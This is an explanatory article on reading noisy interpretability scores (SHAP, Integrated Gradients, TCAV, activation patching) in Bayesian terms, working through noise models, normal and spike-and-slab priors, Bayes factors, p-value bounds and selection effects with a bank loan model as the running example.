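# Bayesian interpretation of noisy feature-attribution and interpretability scores

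## What do interpretability scores measure, and why are they noisy?

Interpretability methods are used to find which parts of a machine-learning model, or of its input, matter to the model's output. Most of them return a number for each candidate: an input feature such as a pixel or a word, a human concept such as "striped", or an internal component such as a neuron. Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default, and an interpretability method gives the feature "changed address in the past year" a score of 0.30. A reviewer cannot tell from this score alone whether the feature affects the output, because the score may be based on a small random sample of altered applications, on a formula that only approximates the intended quantity, or on a quantity other than the one the reviewer has in mind. In a Bayesian interpretation, the reviewer treats the score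 as evidence and uses it to calculate the probability that the feature has the effect.

To answer the reviewer's question, someone must first specify an intervention. An effect is the change in the model's output under a stated intervention on the feature, concept or component. The reviewer might take one applicant's file, switch "changed address" from yes to no, leave every other entry alone, run the model again and subtract one output from the other. A colleague might also change the entries that usually change with an address, such as length of tenancy, which would be a different intervention with a different effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes the user's question in similar terms, as a question about how the model behaves when one feature moves within a stated distance of its present value.

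### The main kinds of score

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the model's output and xᵢ the feature. It measures how fast the output changes as the feature moves slightly from its current value. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every feature. But people usually want to know the effect of a larger change, which the gradient can miss. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat beyond x = 1.

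Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradient along a straight line to the actual input x from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of any signal (a black image, for instance):

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The feature scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model.

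Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Players join a team one at a time, each earns credit for what the team gains on their arrival, and the credit is then averaged over all possible orders of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on this idea, with features as the players. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and there are d features in all, the value of feature i is a sum over every set S that leaves i out:

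φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The sum has so many terms that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the general limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, most software samples orders or subsets at random. Few models can run with entries missing, so absent features have to be filled in. One rule fills them with values from reference data, whatever the remaining features are. Another, the conditional rule, uses values that are plausible given the remaining features. The two rules agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional rule and offer independence as a simplifying assumption to make it computable.

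*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model near one input. LIME makes many perturbed copies of the input, records the output of the network f on each, and gives more weight to copies close to the original. It then fits a linear model g by minimising L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the squared error over the copies, π is the closeness weighting and Ω is a penalty on complexity. The coefficients of g are the scores. A new set of copies generally gives somewhat different coefficients, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in this process.

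TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), introduced by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, scores a model's sensitivity to a concept. To test the concept "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then records the activations (the numbers that the units of one chosen layer produce) for both. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the vector v perpendicular to its boundary is used as the direction of "striped" in activation space. The concept sensitivity of the class "zebra" on one image is the slope of the zebra output h along that direction, ∇h · v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images on which this slope is positive. A score of 0.30 would mean that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra output on 30% of zebra images, however small the increase. A different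 set of random pictures gives a different v, so Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier many times and apply a significance test.

Activation patching is the usual tool for internal components. A researcher runs the model on two matched prompts that differ in, for example, one name, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and records the change in some output measure M. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write a for the original activation and δ for the difference between the two runs, so that the measured change is

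Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

This score is itself an effect in the sense defined above, because the researcher actually carries out the intervention, but it requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching avoids this by using the gradient approximation ∇M · δ, which again estimates the effect of a finite change from a local slope. A single backward pass covers all components.

### Three numbers behind one score

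It is easy to run together three different things when looking at the reviewer's 0.30. The method aims at a mathematically defined quantity, q, such as an exact Shapley value. The software returns an estimate of that quantity, s, which is the score. The reviewer wants to know the effect, θ. If s̄ is the average score over endless repetitions of the same procedure, the total error splits into three parts:

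s − θ = (s − s̄) + (s̄ − q) + (q − θ)

The term s − s̄ is sampling error, which shrinks as the software uses more inputs, perturbations or runs. The term s̄ − q is approximation error, which comes from a shortcut in the calculation. The term q − θ is the mismatch between the quantity and the effect, which would exist even if the calculation were perfect. Approximation error and mismatch together make up the systematic error, which more samples do not remove.

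A model with two features is enough to produce all of them. Sarpong and Commey use f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Say the reader wants to know how far the output falls when x₁ drops to 0 and x₂ stays at 1. It falls all the way to 0, so θ = 1. The Shapley value with a baseline of (0, 0) is something else. If x₁ arrives first it adds nothing, because x₂ is still 0; if it arrives second it adds 1; the average is q = 0.50. Now let a program estimate this from ten randomly drawn orders. In about 12% of runs x₁ will come second in exactly three of them, and the program will return s = 0.30. The sampling error is then −0.20 and the mismatch −0.50. Drawing 10,000 orders would cut the typical sampling error to 0.005 and leave the mismatch untouched. (Nobody needs to sample when there are only two orders, but an image with thousands of pixels leaves little choice.)

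Approximating Integrated Gradients numerically on the same model introduces error. The exact integral for x₁ is again 0.50, but a five-step sum that evaluates the gradient at the end of each step gives 0.60. Twenty steps give 0.525. The five-step result is the same on every run, so perfect agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that a score is accurate.

If the baseline is moved to (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of zero because x₁ has the same value at both ends of the path, yet setting x₁ to 0 still removes the entire output. Sarpong and Commey regard both sets of scores as valid relative to their baselines. It is a mistake to use either set to answer a question about a different comparison. Bilodeau and colleagues point out more generally that a positive score from this family of methods does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero score does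 not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. They also prove that such scores can be no better than guessing for answering some questions.

### How large the systematic errors are in practice

Approximation error is easiest to see in attribution patching, because researchers can run activation patching on the same components and compare the scores. The agreement is sometimes poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the method succeeds at finding relevant connections, but that its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the activation-patching scores (R² = 0.27) and tended to overstate the effect about twofold. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two techniques in two models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. In one of them, π0.5, the scores showed no significant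 correlation (r = 0.089, p = 0.49), and for one type of perturbation attribution patching gave a large positive effect where activation patching gave a negative one.

Zhang and Wang trace the error to its source with a Taylor expansion:

Δ − ∇M · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, so the leading term measures how far the output curves away from its tangent over the length of the patch. In tests on three model families, this curvature came mainly from the layers downstream of the component. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and nearly uncorrelated with it. Computing the quadratic term takes one additional backward pass. A version that splits the patch into five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82% on the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

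Averaging over many prompts may not cancel such errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that the errors of many components share a sign on a single prompt, and that the same components have similar errors across many prompts of one task. In an illustration on the small language model GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. The researchers measured exact effects on a few prompts, took each component's mean error there, and added it to that component's average score on other prompts. On a task of completing factual statements, this removed 75% to 79% of the error in the averages. The correction could work only because the errors recur from one set of prompts to another, which independent noise would not do.

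Even an exactly measured score can fail to match what a researcher wants to know. A researcher can patch by inserting the corrupted activation into a clean run ("noising") or by restoring the clean activation in a corrupted run ("denoising"). In the model x₁x₂, with x₁ as the component and x₂ as the rest of the network, noising gives 1 and denoising gives 0. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference is always an interaction term, which measures how much a component's contribution depends on the state of the rest of the network. The paper uses exact patching throughout and ranks attention heads (the components that move information between words) in both directions. The two rankings were almost identical on a subject–verb agreement task, where the paired prompts differ in a single word, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On a task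 of working out which of two named people receives something, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Some heads in GPT-2 small take over only when others fail. Noising one head at a time gives these backups low scores, which correctly measure what happens when one head fails alone but are a poor guide to whether that head has a role.

### Bayes' rule, and whose uncertainty it describes

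Let H₁ be the hypothesis that switching the address entry changes the bank model's output for this applicant, and H₀ the hypothesis that it does not. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, states that the odds on H₁ after seeing the score equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times more probable the score is under H₁ than under H₀:

P(H₁ | s) / P(H₀ | s) = [P(s | H₁) / P(s | H₀)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₀)]

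The prior is the probability the investigator gives each possible effect before seeing the score; here it determines the odds at the far right. The noise model, or likelihood, is the probability of each possible score given the true effect, and it determines the Bayes factor, the ratio in the middle. The posterior, on the left, is what the investigator should believe after seeing the score. When effects vary in size, the same rule is p(θ | s) ∝ p(s | θ) p(θ), with probability densities in place of probabilities.

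If one candidate feature in ten has an effect, the prior odds are 1 to 9. If a score of 0.30 is also six times as probable for a feature with an effect as for one without, then a feature with that score has posterior odds of 6 to 9, or a 0.40 probability of having an effect. This probability is close to the score only by coincidence, because the score is measured in units of model output and is not a probability.

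The noise model has to account for every source of difference between θ and s. If it includes only sampling error, the posterior describes q rather than θ. In the x₁x₂ example, 10,000 sampled orders would justify near-certainty that the Shapley value is close to 0.50. A reader who mistook that value for the effect of setting x₁ to 0 would be very confident in an estimate half the size of the true effect.

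Probability here describes the investigator's uncertainty about the network. A trained network with fixed weights is a deterministic function, at least when nobody adds randomness to its output, so switching the address entry for one applicant has a definite effect, which the investigator has not computed. Similarly, someone who has never looked up the millionth decimal of π can reasonably give a probability of one in ten to its being a 7, although nothing about π is random. Given the score and the prior, one investigator may assign a probability of 0.40 that a feature has an effect, and another with better evidence about the same network can properly assign a different probability.

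So the investigator can often remove the uncertainty by carrying out the intervention. For one feature and one applicant, that takes two runs of the model, and an inference from a score is unlikely to do better. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend querying the model repeatedly once the question is concrete. Inference becomes useful when there are too many interventions to run. For example, Zhang and colleagues worked with a 32-billion-parameter model that has tens of thousands of components in each layer, and exact patching needs a separate run for each component on every prompt.

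Inference is also needed when the question is about a population of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that activation patching gives the exact effect for one fixed pair of inputs, while researchers usually want the average effect over all the inputs that a behaviour covers. They have only a finite sample of those inputs, and the effect varies considerably from one to the next. So even though the network is deterministic and each measurement is exact, the average is an estimate, with sampling error that comes from the choice of prompts.

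## How does a noisy score become a probability that a feature has an effect?

The bank's reviewer needs a noise model and a prior to turn the score of 0.30 into a probability. Let the effect θ be the average change in the predicted probability of default, across all the bank's applicants, when someone switches "changed address" and leaves the other entries alone. The software estimates θ from a random sample of applicants and reports a standard error, e, of 0.12. The standard error is the standard deviation that the score would show if the software drew fresh samples many times. An average over a reasonably large random sample follows a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, so the noise model is

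s | θ ~ N(θ, e²)

where N(a, b) stands for a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. It covers sampling error only; systematic error would widen it or move its centre. The score lies z = s/e = 2.5 standard errors from zero.

### A prior in which every feature has some effect

Suppose the reviewer gives θ a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation t = 0.30. Before seeing the score, the reviewer then regards positive and negative effects as equally probable, and gives a 95% probability to effects between −0.59 and 0.59. Bayes' rule multiplies the noise model by the prior:

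p(θ | s) ∝ exp[−(s − θ)²/(2e²)] × exp[−θ²/(2t²)]

Expanding the squares and dropping whatever does not contain θ leaves

p(θ | s) ∝ exp{−½ [(1/e² + 1/t²) θ² − 2(s/e²) θ]}

The exponent is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is also normal, and completing the square gives its variance and mean:

posterior variance = 1/(1/e² + 1/t²) = e² × t²/(t² + e²)

posterior mean = s × t²/(t² + e²)

The posterior mean is the score multiplied by the shrinkage factor, t²/(t² + e²), which lies between 0 and 1. Here the factor is 0.09/0.1044 = 0.862, so the posterior mean is 0.862 × 0.30, or about 0.26, and the posterior standard deviation is √(0.862 × 0.0144), or about 0.11. If the standard error were as large as t, the posterior mean would be half the score, or 0.15.

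The probability that the effect lies in a given range is the area under the posterior curve over that range. Zero is 2.32 posterior standard deviations below the mean, so the probability that the effect is positive is about 99%. An effect of 0.1 (ten percentage points of default probability) is 1.42 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 is about 92%. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.04 to 0.48.

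Geneticists use the same formulas when they test large numbers of genetic variants for a link with a disease. Wakefield (2007), in *A Bayesian Measure of the Probability of False Discovery*, recommends shrinkage when standard errors are large, because it reduces the reporting of chance associations based on little data. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, apply the normal update to feature attribution. They put a normal prior on the weights of a linear model and obtain a normal posterior for each feature's attribution, with a standard deviation proportional to the feature's distance from its baseline. Their uncertainty is about which model the training data support, whereas the bank's model is fixed and the reviewer is uncertain only about a feature's effect.

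### A prior that allows for no effect

A normal prior gives zero probability to an effect of exactly zero, and that probability stays zero whatever the score. A reviewer who suspects that the model ignores the address entry needs a spike-and-slab prior, which puts some probability on exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the rest over a range of sizes (the slab). *Spike and slab variable selection* traces the idea to Lempers (1971) and to Mitchell and Beauchamp (1988), whose slab was flat. In the address example, the slab is the normal distribution with standard deviation 0.30.

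Under H₀, the hypothesis of no effect, the score is pure sampling error and follows N(0, e²). Under H₁ it is the sum of an effect drawn from the slab and an independent sampling error. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score follows N(0, e² + t²). The Bayes factor is the ratio of these two densities at the observed score:

BF = √(e²/(e² + t²)) × exp{(s²/2) × [1/e² − 1/(e² + t²)]}

The difference in square brackets equals t²/[e²(e² + t²)]. Writing z for s/e then gives

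BF = √(e²/(e² + t²)) × exp[(z²/2) × t²/(t² + e²)]

The square root penalizes a slab that allows for many effect sizes, because such a slab spreads its probability over many scores and gives less to each. The exponential grows as the score moves away from zero. For the address feature, the square root is 0.371 and the exponential is 14.8, so the Bayes factor is about 5.5. With even prior odds, the probability of a non-zero effect is 5.5/6.5, or about 85%. If only one candidate feature in ten has an effect, as in the earlier calculation, it is about 38%.

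In *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, Pawel and Held (2024) call this formula a "Bayesian z-test" and trace what may be its earliest version to a 1936 paper by Harold Jeffreys. They give a more general form in which the slab can have a nonzero mean. The formula treats the standard error as known, and they warn that the normal approximation can be inadequate for small samples. By the conventional thresholds they cite, a Bayes factor above 3 is substantial evidence and one above 10 is strong, so 5.5 is substantial.

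Sampling four times as many applicants would halve the standard error to 0.06, and if the score stayed at 0.30, the Bayes factor would rise to about 33,000. When extra samples are easy to get, drawing them will usually do more to settle whether the feature has an effect than debating the choice of slab, provided that sampling error is the only error.

A score can also be evidence against an effect. A score of exactly zero leaves only the penalty, 0.371, so it favours "no effect" by 2.7 to 1. *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases* describes how geneticists use such evidence when they assume that exactly one variant in a region of the genome causes a disease. They divide each variant's Bayes factor by the sum of the Bayes factors in the region to get the probability that it is the cause. If the reviewer knew that exactly one of ten features had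 an effect, and the other nine scored zero with the same standard error, the probability for the address feature would be 5.5/(5.5 + 9 × 0.371), or 62%. Without the nine zero scores, it would be 38%.

The spike at exactly zero can stand for a narrow range of effects around zero, which is useful because few features of a trained network are likely to have an effect of exactly zero. *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) uses this approximation for drug trials, and reports that it is good if the range extends less than a quarter of the standard error from zero. For the address feature, a quarter of the standard error is 0.03, so the spike can stand for any effect smaller than that. The approximation gets worse as the sample grows, because the standard error shrinks. With a standard error of 0.012, the limit would be 0.003, and a reviewer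 who considers an effect of 0.02 negligible would have to replace the spike with a narrow range.

### Why one score gives both 99% and 85%

The 85% is the probability that the feature has any effect, and the 99% is the probability that the effect is positive if there is one.

| Posterior quantity | Normal prior | Spike-and-slab prior, even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the effect is zero | 0% | 15% |
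| Probability that the effect is positive | 99% | 84% |
| Probability that the effect is negative | 1% | 1% |
| Probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 | 92% | 78% |
| Mean effect | 0.26 | 0.22 |

In both columns, a positive effect is about 98 times as probable as a negative one. The spike's 15% reduces the probabilities of positive and negative effects by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the likely direction of an effect if one exists.

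The 99% and the Bayes factor can both be calculated from the normal prior and posterior. The 99% is the area under the posterior to the right of zero. The Bayes factor for an effect is the prior's height at zero divided by the posterior's height at zero. *A general approximation to nested Bayes factors with informed priors* (2022) uses this identity, which is called the Savage–Dickey ratio. For the address feature, the heights are 1.33 and 0.242, so the Bayes factor is 5.5.

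The normal prior is the better choice for a reviewer who already accepts that the model uses the address entry to some degree and wants to know whether it raises or lowers the predictions, or whether the effect is large enough to matter. If the bank tolerates effects of up to 0.1, the number to report is the 92% probability of a larger effect. *Indices of Effect Existence and Significance in the Bayesian Framework* describes a related measure, the share of the posterior that falls in a "region of practical equivalence", meaning a range of effects too small to matter. With a range of −0.1 to 0.1, that share is 8% under the normal prior, and calculating it doesn't require a spike in the prior.

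The spike-and-slab prior suits a researcher who is screening thousands of attention heads, most of which probably do nothing for the task, to decide which ones to test with exact activation patching. The decision also depends on what the mistakes cost. Wakefield shows that a researcher who wants to minimise the expected cost should report an association when

P(H₁ | s) ≥ 1/(1 + cost of a missed effect / cost of a false discovery)

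If missing a real effect is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%. In a population where one head in ten matters, a head with the same score and standard error as the address feature has a 38% probability of mattering, so it is worth testing. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 80%, and 38% is well below it.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, argue that dividing effects into present and absent is usually artificial in the human sciences, because real effects vary and can be positive in one population and negative in another. This objection to asking whether an effect exists also applies to some extent here, because a network component's effect can vary a good deal from prompt to prompt. It is weaker when there really is a "no effect" group, as when many of a network's components contribute almost nothing to the behaviour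 under study.

### What the p-value leaves out

A conventional significance test of the same score gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.012, which means that a score at least 0.30 away from zero would occur about 1.2% of the time if the effect were exactly zero. The probability that the feature has no effect is higher, at 15% with even prior odds and 62% if only one candidate in ten has an effect. People often mistake the p-value for this probability.

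The gap arises partly because a p-value does not account for the prior odds, and partly because it does not account for how probable the score is under H₁. A score of 0.30 is improbable if there is no effect, but it is not especially probable if there is one, because the slab also allows for scores such as 0.05 or −0.40.

The p-value also covers scores more extreme than the one observed, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains. A score at least 0.30 from zero has a probability of 35% under the slab and 1.2% under H₀, a ratio of 28. For a score of exactly 0.30, the ratio is 5.5. Wakefield makes the same comparison for a genetic estimate of 0.27 with a standard error of 0.10. By an earlier measure based on results at least this extreme, the data were 150 times more probable under an association, while the Bayes factor for the estimate itself was about 9.

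Sellke and colleagues demonstrate the problem by simulating a series of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among trials with a p-value very close to 0.05, the share of ineffective drugs is at least 23% whatever sizes the real effects have, and typically close to 50%. Among trials with a p-value close to 0.01, it is at least 7% and typically about 15%. This is consistent with the 15% for the address feature, which has a p-value of 0.012.

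The same paper gives a way to limit the damage when a p-value is all that the reader has. If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. If there is an effect, small values should be more common, and the paper represents this with the family of densities ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and lower values pile up more probability near zero. The Bayes factor for an effect is then just ξp^(ξ−1). Setting the derivative of its logarithm, 1/ξ + ln p, to zero shows that the most favourable choice is ξ = −1/ln p. Substituting this gives the largest Bayes factor that the family allows:

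BF ≤ 1/(−e p ln p), for p < 1/e

In this formula, e is Euler's number, about 2.718. For the address feature, the bound is about 6.8, so if the prior odds are even, the probability of an effect is at most 87%. A p-value of 0.05 gives a bound of only 2.5.

The bound applies to a broad but restricted set of alternatives. Sellke and colleagues find that it closely matches the bound over all priors that have a single peak and are symmetrical about zero. Normal slabs with mean zero have a slightly lower maximum Bayes factor, about 5.5 for this score, so the slab in the running example is close to the most favourable of its kind. A prior that put all its probability under H₁ on an effect of exactly 0.30 would give a Bayes factor of 23, but no one would choose that prior without first seeing the score.

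Sellke and colleagues concede that critics can call the bound biased against the null hypothesis, because it uses the alternative most favourable to an effect. They prefer a proper Bayes factor wherever the alternative can be specified. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) examines a different approximation, which uses the height of the slab at the estimate instead of averaging over the slab. For the address feature, this approximation gives 5.52 and the exact formula gives 5.49.

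The p-value does much better on questions of direction. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* shows that when the prior is nearly flat over the plausible range, the one-sided p-value equals the posterior probability that the effect has the opposite sign to the estimate. That probability is 0.6% for the address feature, and it rises only to 1.0% under the normal prior with t = 0.30. *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* quotes Jeffreys as accepting this reading "provided that there is no question whether the difference is zero". Berger (2003) likewise says that p-values and posteriors disagree mainly in tests of precise hypotheses such as θ = 0.

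### Wrong signs and exaggerated sizes among selected scores

Researchers seldom report a score picked at random. They compute scores for many candidates and discuss the ones that stand out, which changes what a reader should expect of them. Gelman and Carlin analyse what happens to estimates that pass a significance test. They define the Type S (sign) error rate as the probability that such an estimate has the wrong sign, and the exaggeration ratio as the average absolute size of such estimates divided by the true effect. For a true effect D > 0 and a normal estimate with standard error e,

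power = Φ(D/e − 1.96) + Φ(−D/e − 1.96)

sign error rate = Φ(−D/e − 1.96) / power

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and power is the probability that the estimate passes the test at all. With a standard error of 0.12, a score has to be at least 0.235 from zero to pass. The following values come from applying the definitions to three possible true effects.

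| True effect | Probability of passing | Wrong sign among those that pass | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 12% | 5.7 times |
| 0.12 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 times |
| 0.30 | 71% | below 0.001% | 1.2 times |

A feature with a true effect of 0.05 can pass only if sampling error inflates its score almost fivefold or pushes it far enough in the wrong direction. This can happen even with unbiased noise, because each score is right on average over all samples, but the selection keeps only the samples in which it came out large.

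Gelman and Carlin discuss a published survey in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be far smaller. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from a survey of that size would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would exaggerate the difference 25-fold on average. The survey's data alone would not reveal these errors, since the estimate was statistically significant (p = 0.015).

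The calculation requires a value for D from outside the data. Using the score of 0.30 as the true effect would give the reassuring last row of the table, but Gelman and Carlin warn that a design calculation adds nothing when the assumed effect comes from the same data. It is also somewhat unclear how people should use these error rates. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) says that he recommends them to others but would not typically use them himself, because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, Lakens (2025) was surprised by this, since Gelman and Carlin had urged researchers in their 2014 paper to do the calculations both before and after collecting data.

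A posterior averages over the prior, so it doesn't require a single assumed value of D. Gelman and Carlin mention this more direct Bayesian calculation in a note. Under the normal prior, features that score s have an average effect of 0.862 × s. Because this holds for every value of s, it also holds for any group that a researcher selects by score. On average, the scores in the group are too large by a factor of 1/0.862, or 1.16, and shrinkage removes exactly that excess.

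The correction is much larger when most candidates have no effect. If one feature in ten has an effect, a feature that scores 0.30 has a 0.38 probability of having one, and the average effect among those that do is 0.26. The average effect of all features with that score is therefore 0.38 × 0.26, or about 0.10, a third of the score. In both cases the correction works only if the prior matches the mix of effects among the candidates. A reviewer who used the normal prior when nine features in ten have no effect would report an average effect of 0.26 for features whose true average is about 0.10.

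## How much does the choice of prior change the answer?

The Bayes factor of 5.5 for the address feature multiplies whatever odds the reviewer starts with. A prior probability of 50% becomes a posterior probability of 85%, 5% becomes 22%, and 1% becomes 5%. Two reviewers who start from different odds will still disagree after seeing the score, and the ratio between their odds will be unchanged.

A reviewer who gives each of 1,000 features even odds of having an effect expects about 500 of them to have one, so even odds are a definite claim about the model, not a neutral starting point. Jeffreys recommended even odds for a narrower case, in which a scientist proposes adding one parameter to an established law. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) quotes his view that such a parameter is as likely to be needed as not. Screening a long list of candidates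 is different because nobody had a reason to propose most of them.

### The width of the slab

The reviewer also has to choose t, the standard deviation of the slab. Berger and Sellke (1987) call the choice of this scale "particularly troubling". The values below illustrate the problem for the address feature, with the score kept at 0.30, the standard error at 0.12, and even prior odds.

| Slab standard deviation | Bayes factor | Probability of an effect | Mean effect, if there is one |
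|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.2 | 54% | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 2.8 | 73% | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 5.5 | 85% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 72% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 48% | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 8% | 0.30 |

When the reviewer widens the slab tenfold, from 0.30 to 3, the Bayes factor falls from 5.5 to 0.9, and the same score no longer supports an effect. The wider slab spreads its probability over many more scores, so less of it falls near the observed one. If there is an effect, the probability of a score between 0.29 and 0.31 is 1.6% with t = 0.30 but only 0.26% with t = 3, slightly less than the 0.29% that sampling error alone would give.

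For a slab much wider than the standard error, the Bayes factor formula reduces to

BF ≈ (e/t) × exp(z²/2)

For a score 2.5 standard errors from zero, the exponential is 22.8 whatever the slab. The ratio e/t falls towards zero as the slab widens. A flat slab over an infinite range would therefore favour "no effect" without limit, however large the score, which the statistician M. S. Bartlett called a "silly answer" in 1957.

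In *A Statistical Paradox*, Lindley (1957) shrank the same ratio by reducing e. He kept the slab fixed and increased the sample size while holding the result just significant at the 5% level. Starting from even odds, the probability of no effect is 16% with 10 observations, 37% with 100, 50% with 300 and 95% with about 100,000. So a significance test can reject the hypothesis of no effect even when its posterior probability is 95%. Suppose the bank's software samples a hundred times as many applicants and returns a score of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.012. The p-value is still 0.012, but with t = 0.30 the Bayes factor is again 0.9, because a slab that wide rarely produces an effect as small as 0.03.

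Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, writes that statisticians often confuse the two results. He uses "Lindley's paradox" only for the effect of a growing sample and calls the effect of a widening slab "Bartlett's Anomaly". Wagenmakers and Ly trace both to Jeffreys's papers of the 1930s.

A very wide prior, often chosen to assume as little as possible, does little harm when estimating the size of an effect known to exist. In the last column of the table, the estimate barely moves between t = 0.30 and t = 30, and the 95% credible interval changes only from 0.04–0.48 at t = 0.30 to 0.06–0.53 at t = 3. A prior that is nearly flat around the score has nearly the same height for every plausible effect, and that height cancels when the posterior is scaled to add up to 1. It doesn't cancel when testing whether an effect exists, because the spike has no matching factor.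 A wide slab is then a strong assumption that any effect is probably huge. With t = 3, 74% of the slab lies beyond ±1, although a probability of default cannot change by more than 1.

The bank could avoid this problem by using a flat slab from −1 to 1, which gives a Bayes factor of 3.4. Researchers who patch activations often lack such limits, because they measure changes in a model's raw outputs, which have no fixed range.

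Jeffreys concluded that testing and estimation need different priors. He argued that merely suggesting a parameter is zero implies some presumption that it is fairly small. A reviewer also has to choose the width of the slab before seeing the score. After a small score, anyone can say that the slab was too wide. Wagenmakers and Ly point out that if this excuse were always acceptable, no data could count in favour of "no effect".

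The inferred direction of the effect, like its estimated size, depends much less on the prior's width. With t = 3, the reviewer should think it slightly more likely than not that the feature has no effect, but be 99% sure that the effect is positive if it exists. Wagenmakers and Ly construct a series of datasets in which the odds of a positive versus a negative effect stay at 48 to 1, while the Bayes factor for there being any effect falls from 2 with 20 observations to 1/2 with 332. They describe this combination of beliefs as coherent, if counter-intuitive.

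### Where a prior for one feature can come from

The most direct source for a prior is a record of earlier interventions. Suppose the bank's validation team intervened on 40 randomly chosen entries and 10 had an effect. If all base rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability for the next entry is (10 + 1)/(40 + 2), or 26%, and the score of 0.30 raises it to 66%. If the team had picked those 40 entries because they looked important, 26% would be too high for an ordinary entry.

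The earlier interventions need to match the one in question. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoder features that each respond to one vocabulary item. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Deleting such features lowered the model's output for that item in 178 of 208 layer conditions. This 86% is a share of conditions, not features, so it can't serve directly as the prior for one feature. The answer also depended on the outcome measured. In one family of autoencoders, the item returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives a reason to expect low base rates from single deletions: other features may carry the same information.

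Interventions also show how large effects usually are, and the slab's width should match those sizes. Another method's scores are a poor substitute. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that, for features selected by the size of their coefficients, the coefficients were more than 100 times larger than the effects of steering the model. In the table above, a slab 100 times too wide changes the evidence from 5.5 to 1 for an effect to 11 to 1 against it.

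Sparsity findings can also supply a base rate. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons were enough to make Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects almost as well as the full model, with the other neurons held at their average activations. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons of this type, so if only those 200 mattered, the base rate would be about 1 in 2,300. A Bayes factor of 5.5 would then give a neuron a 0.2% probability of mattering. With a slab 2.5 times as wide as the standard error, as in the bank's case, the neuron's score would have to lie 4.5 standard errors from zero for that probability to reach 50%.

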